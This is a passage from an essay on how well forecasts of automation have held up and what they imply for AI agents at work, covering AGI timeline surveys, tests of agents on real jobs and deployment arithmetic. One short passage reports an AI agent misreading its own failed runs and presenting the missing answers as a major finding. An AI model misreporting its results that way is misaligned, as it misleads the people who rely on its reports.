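Forecasters also predict some advances too late. Of the Japanese survey topics that experts had expected to come true after the date of the review, 20 to 30 percent had already done so, at least partly. Thirteen topics from the 1992 survey came true more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine. In the survey published in 1997, experts expected scientists to be able to clone farm animals from ordinary body cells by 2015. Scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, shortly after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the survey method, which reports the middle answer and so hides the answers of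 the few people who expect a breakthrough.

Forecasters have also misjudged AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Both groups had clearly expected slower progress, although one surprise does not prove that their probabilities were bad, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

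The best-known example is driving. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers were good at work that people could reduce to rules. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to make sense of so much at once. The evidence at the time supported them. In March 2004, the best vehicle in DARPA's driverless desert race covered a little over seven of about 140 miles.

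Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. In 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles in traffic, with people in the driver's seat ready to take over. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules of driving, but engineers found they didn't need to, because software could learn much of the task from examples.

*The New Division of Labor* (2004) used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be hard to automate. Within about six years, Google's cars could drive themselves in traffic, but driverless taxis took another ten years to reach the public. Someone who watched Google's cars in 2010 and concluded that taxi drivers would lose their jobs by 2015 would also have been wrong. Engineers still had to make the cars handle the many rare situations that come up in driving, and that took longer than teaching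 a car to turn left.

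## What the misses imply for forecasts of AI agents at work

Forecasts about AI agents are as easy to misread as the old ones about pilots. A claim that AI will do office work by 2030 could mean that AI will be able to do the work, that employers will use it for the work, or that it will replace office workers. Most of the best-known forecasts in 2026 are about what AI will be able to do.

### What forecasters expect

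The most carefully defined forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), asking when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as an AI system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

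The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave 2047. Quoting the 2050 date without that condition overstates the forecast, because the experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance by then.

This forecast is about capability, with a limit on price. Its definition is strict because the date for all occupations depends on the hardest one. But a system can fail at a tenth of the tasks and still qualify, and an aircraft would still need a captain if a machine did 90 percent of the captain's tasks.

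On average, the same experts gave a 70 percent chance that by 2040 AI's impact on society will be at least comparable to electricity's.

The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said this was at least most of a decade away. Once machines do AI research as well as people, Patel expects them to make so much progress in a single year that other fields soon follow.

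Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that progress will speed up so much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself that fast with a fixed supply of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Even if machines could do every job by then, they would not necessarily have displaced the people doing them.

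*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's group, describes an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This definition includes an employer's decision, but only a hypothetical one, so an AI could meet it while the company keeps its programmers.

Some of these dates have changed a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. None of these forecasters gave a date by which a particular group of workers would lose their jobs, as *Robotic Nation* did for pilots.

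### What agents do now

AI agents do the most work at the companies that make them. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Patel gathered three more figures. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 during the summer. And METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI.

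These figures are strong evidence that companies use agents heavily, but weaker evidence that agents can replace programmers. Autopilots also flew most of a typical flight in 2003, but they did not replace pilots. Someone still has to decide what the code should do and judge whether it does, and a count of code contributions doesn't measure that work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But a manager would have rejected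 or sent back the work on every task.

Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about those models. The agents did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment.

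In November Epoch tried two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its overall index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the employee standard. But Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

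The sample is small and comes from one employer. A broader test, the Remote Labor Index, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good. When the index first appeared, the best agent automated 2.5 percent of the projects. Claude Fable 5 later automated 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

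An agent that fails five times out of six can still be worth using if the client can throw away bad work. Suppose a company pays freelancers $500 a project, and letting an agent try first costs $30, mostly for a person to check the result. The agent then pays for itself if it succeeds more than 6 percent of the time. At 2.5 percent, the company would lose $17.50 a project, and at 15.8 percent it would save $49. An improvement of 13 percentage points could therefore make agents worth paying for, even though freelancers would still do most of the work. The prices are made up, and the calculation assumes that the checker never accepts bad work. An airline could not use the same approach, because it can't throw away a failed flight and have pilots redo it.

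Outside the AI companies, many people use AI, but often not for much of the day. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and that use was concentrated in a few places and tasks. Narayanan estimated in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, that generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. That estimate predates the agents of 2026, so the share is probably higher now.

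### Mathematics came early

The early-2000s forecasts about pilots were too bold, but recent forecasts about AI in mathematics have been too cautious. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help substantially in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). By the fall of 2026, an OpenAI model had solved one in 88 hours.

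The experts gave the event a 60 percent chance of happening within 15 years, and it did happen, so their forecast was not wrong. But spread evenly, 60 percent over 15 years is only about 4 percent a year, and they clearly did not expect it so soon.

The panel also underestimated how fast AI would improve at software. METR measures the length of the tasks, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In the spring of 2026 the best model managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

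In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago skeptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems. Aaronson objects to people who now say that nobody ever doubted AI could do this and pick a new test. That is also a fair criticism of anyone who uses the failed pilot forecasts to dismiss all forecasts about AI.

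Mathematics is also an unusually easy field in which to use an unreliable machine. A wrong proof harms nobody, and people can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. An agent can fail a thousand times and still be useful if it succeeds once. Patel concedes that AI has made the most progress on the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, but argues that AI research is similar, because companies mostly want to know which training method works best. The comparison is reasonable, though running a large training experiment takes far more time and money than checking a proof.

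### The argument for slow deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow deployment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy about as much as electricity did, but over decades. They distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. People and companies then have to adopt the products and change how they work, which takes longer still.

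The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors saw little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more freedom. Employers who give office staff an AI agent without changing anything else might also see little benefit.

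Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why some machines learn slowly. AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess, learned in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect more data. But that took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and companies could expand only as fast as safety allowed.

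Forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they tend to ask about exams and other tests. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but lawyers do not answer exam questions at work. According to the two researchers, tasks that are easy to measure are less likely to resemble the complex work professionals do. Brain made a similar mistake when he used chess to predict the job market.

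In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasts Kokotajlo made in 2021 about the years up to 2026 were eerily accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its social effects, which Kokotajlo conceded. Brain was similarly right about processing power and wrong about pilots. These are only two cases, but both men could extend a trend in the technology and had no comparable trend for how people would respond to it.

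### The reply

Most critics accept part of this argument. *AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, agrees that benchmarks can mislead and that new technology spreads slowly where safety is at stake. But it disagrees with the comparison to electricity, arguing that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

A stronger objection is that AI might remove the barriers to its own use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that very capable systems could adapt to each organization, fix their own deployment problems and learn on the job. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electric motors, but an AI agent can suggest a better layout. Competition between companies and countries would also push them to move faster.

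Supporters of this view also point out that people have taken up AI quickly, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months. Skeptics answer that signing up for a chatbot is very different from rebuilding a company around one. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about comparisons with personal computers. The share of American adults who had used generative AI after two years was twice the share who had used a PC after three, but PCs were expensive and people may have used them for more hours.

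AI could probably remove some obstacles much faster than others. An agent may be able to connect itself to a company's old software, write a training manual or draft an application to a regulator. But it can't make 30 million flights happen sooner, or find out today whether a patient will be healthy in five years. It also can't make regulators or customers agree, though it may give them better reasons to.

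Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI are external, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Narayanan later qualified this in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July talk to AI researchers, where he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts improving itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that the speed of human and organizational change would limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities would.

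The speed of AI adoption has so far depended on the field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research often takes another three to five years to become widely used in hospitals, because it first needs approval, integration and training. Both kinds of AI have spread quickly compared with electricity.

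The failed forecasts about pilots and surgeons support the argument that deployment will be slow less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor describe technology that works but spreads slowly, and nobody ever built a pilotless airliner or a robot surgeon for airlines and hospitals to adopt. Automatic landing and self-service elevators are better examples, because both worked for decades before people used them much. The failed forecasts do show how easily someone can see a machine do part of a job and conclude that it will soon do all of it.

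### Which agent work resembles flying or surgery

AI agents write code, answer customers and prepare legal documents. These kinds of work differ in how much they share the features that held back the replacement of pilots and surgeons. The table gives some examples, based on judgments about typical cases. The last column shows how well the experience with pilots and surgeons applies to each.

| Work | Cost of a rare failure | Can someone undo it? | License | Who is liable | Physical handling | Comparison with pilots and surgeons |
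|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Wasted time | Yes | None | Practically nobody | None | Poor |
| Writing code that people test before release | Usually small | Yes | None | Software company | None | Poor |
| Answering customers | An annoyed customer or a wrong refund | Usually | None | The company | None | Poor |
| Paying a company's bills | Possibly very large | Sometimes | Usually none | The company and perhaps its bank | None | Partial |
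| Preparing a court filing | A lost case | Sometimes | A lawyer has to sign | The lawyer | None | Partial |
| Changing software that runs a power grid | Many people without power | Not always in time | Usually none, but strict rules | The grid operator | None | Good |
| Prescribing drugs | A death, or many if the error repeats | Not always | Doctor or other licensed prescriber | Prescriber, clinic and perhaps software maker | None | Good |
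| Caring for patients at home | Injury or death | Often not | Depends on the care | The care company | A great deal | Good |

Most office work is closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Only around a fifth of American workers hold a license or professional certificate, so an employer can usually give an agent a task without asking a regulator. Someone can also delete a bad draft. A company can therefore put an unreliable agent to work and learn from its mistakes, which airlines could not do with an unreliable autopilot.

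Software is also much cheaper to copy than an aircraft. Replacing an airline's fleet with pilotless airliners would have taken decades, but once an agent can do a job well, a company can run a thousand copies the next day. The price of running a model of a given ability has been falling severalfold a year, so a use that costs too much now may soon be affordable. But a thousand copies can make the same mistake at once, much as one fault in the 737 MAX's software grounded a worldwide fleet.

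The most important difference may be that AI helps develop AI, which autopilots never did. Agents now write much of the software at the companies that develop them, so the gap between hardware and software that made Brain's forecast wrong could close faster this time. Nobody knows how much faster, and this is Erdil and Kokotajlo's main disagreement.

Pilots and surgeons are a good comparison for jobs in which a rare mistake can kill someone before anyone can correct it. An agent in such a job has to handle almost every unusual situation, and its owners have to show that it does. In home care, the agent also needs a body. A robot that lifts patients has to cope with people who move unpredictably, just as surgical robots had to cope with soft organs.

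One job can include both kinds of work. A programmer may spend the morning on a website mock-up and the afternoon on a system that controls a hospital's ventilators. An employer might hand the first task to an AI agent within months and the second much later, so the job would shrink or change before it disappeared.

### A job of a hundred steps

Agents often work through many steps in a row, and small error rates compound. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent would get the whole job right only about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the 100th power).

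A person doing the same job would also make mistakes, but would notice many of them and go back. The chance of success rises quickly if the agent, or someone checking its work, does the same:

| Share of errors that someone catches and repairs | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% |

Catching and fixing nine errors in ten improves the result as much as making each step ten times more reliable, so it matters a great deal whether mistakes can be undone. A programmer can find a bad line of code by testing it, in time to fix it, but a surgeon who has cut the wrong duct cannot put it back as it was.

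An agent's errors are often not independent. Suppose nine in ten of its 100-step jobs contain nothing difficult, and it does those perfectly. In the tenth, it misunderstands something and gets 10 percent of the steps wrong. Its average reliability is 99 percent per step, and it succeeds at about 90 percent of jobs. If its errors were independent, it would succeed at about 37 percent.

Clustered errors have a disadvantage too, because trying again does not help. With independent errors, an agent given three attempts at the job would get at least one right about three quarters of the time, and a person could pick that one. With clustered errors, it would fail at the same difficult job each time. A second copy of the model might not catch the error either, because it would probably misinterpret the same thing. GPT-6 Astra made this kind of mistake in the Epoch test, where it looked at the missing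 answers but misinterpreted them as a discovery.

Reliability per step is not enough to forecast whether an agent can do a job. A forecaster also needs to know whether the errors cluster, who would notice them, and whether there would be time to fix them.

### From a capability forecast to a deployment forecast

Even a good forecast of what agents will be able to do has to go through more steps to become a forecast of their use. Someone has to allow the agent to do the work, if the work needs permission, and someone has to want to use it. A simple way to combine these is to multiply three probabilities:

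1. the chance that the agent will be able to do the whole job by a given date;
2. the chance that regulators, insurers or managers will allow it, if it can;
3. the chance that companies will take it up, if it can and they may.

If the three probabilities are 80, 50 and 50 percent, the chance of deployment is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent. A forecaster who is confident about the technology should then still bet against its ordinary use by the forecast date.

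The "if" in the second and third lines is essential because permission and uptake often depend on the same evidence. Estimating their chances separately and then multiplying them assumes that they are unrelated. A record of safe operation that persuades a regulator will probably persuade customers too. If uptake is 90 percent likely once regulators agree, the answer rises from 20 to 36 percent. But regulators might allow the agent only under such close supervision that it saves no money. If that cut the chance of uptake to 20 percent, the answer would be 8 percent.

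The three numbers depend heavily on the kind of work. An agent that writes code for a company's internal use needs no regulator's approval, so the approval number is close to 100 percent. If uptake is 90 percent likely, the same 80 percent capability forecast gives a 72 percent chance of deployment. For an airliner, the capability number would probably be low, since an aircraft that can handle an ordinary flight cannot yet do a pilot's whole job.

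Multiplying the chances of successive stages can make almost anything look unlikely. A forecaster who splits the process into ten stages and gives each an 80 percent chance will get 11 percent, even if passing the first two would make the other eight nearly certain. It is safer to use a few stages and estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Checking the result against similar cases also helps. In 1950, someone could have listed many reasons why building owners would keep their elevator operators, but most of the operators were gone by 1963.

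Companies also need time to adopt an agent after it becomes capable. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of first becoming capable in each year from 2027 to 2030, or 80 percent in total. If companies need one year to start using it widely, as some programmers did with coding assistants, the chance of wide use by the end of 2030 is 60 percent. If they need three years, as hospitals often do with medical AI, the chance is only 20 percent. It would still reach 80 percent by the end of 2033, so dismissing the forecast because no agents were in use in 2030 would probably be a mistake.

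The panel's median date of 2050 is a poor guide to any single job, because its definition is met only when machines can do even the hardest occupation. Agents might be able to do accountants' work many years earlier, for example. To predict when that will happen, forecasters should ask about accountants specifically, and about the whole job, including unusual clients and responsibility for a wrong tax return.

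Companies can use agents without employing fewer people. If agents halve the human work on each project at a ten-person design firm, the firm needs only five people to complete the same number of projects. But if cheaper projects bring in twice as many customers, it still needs ten. Something like this happened in radiology, where AI cut the reading time and doctors ordered more scans. However, customers can double their orders only so many times, and if agents eventually did all the work on a project, the firm would need no designers however many orders it received.
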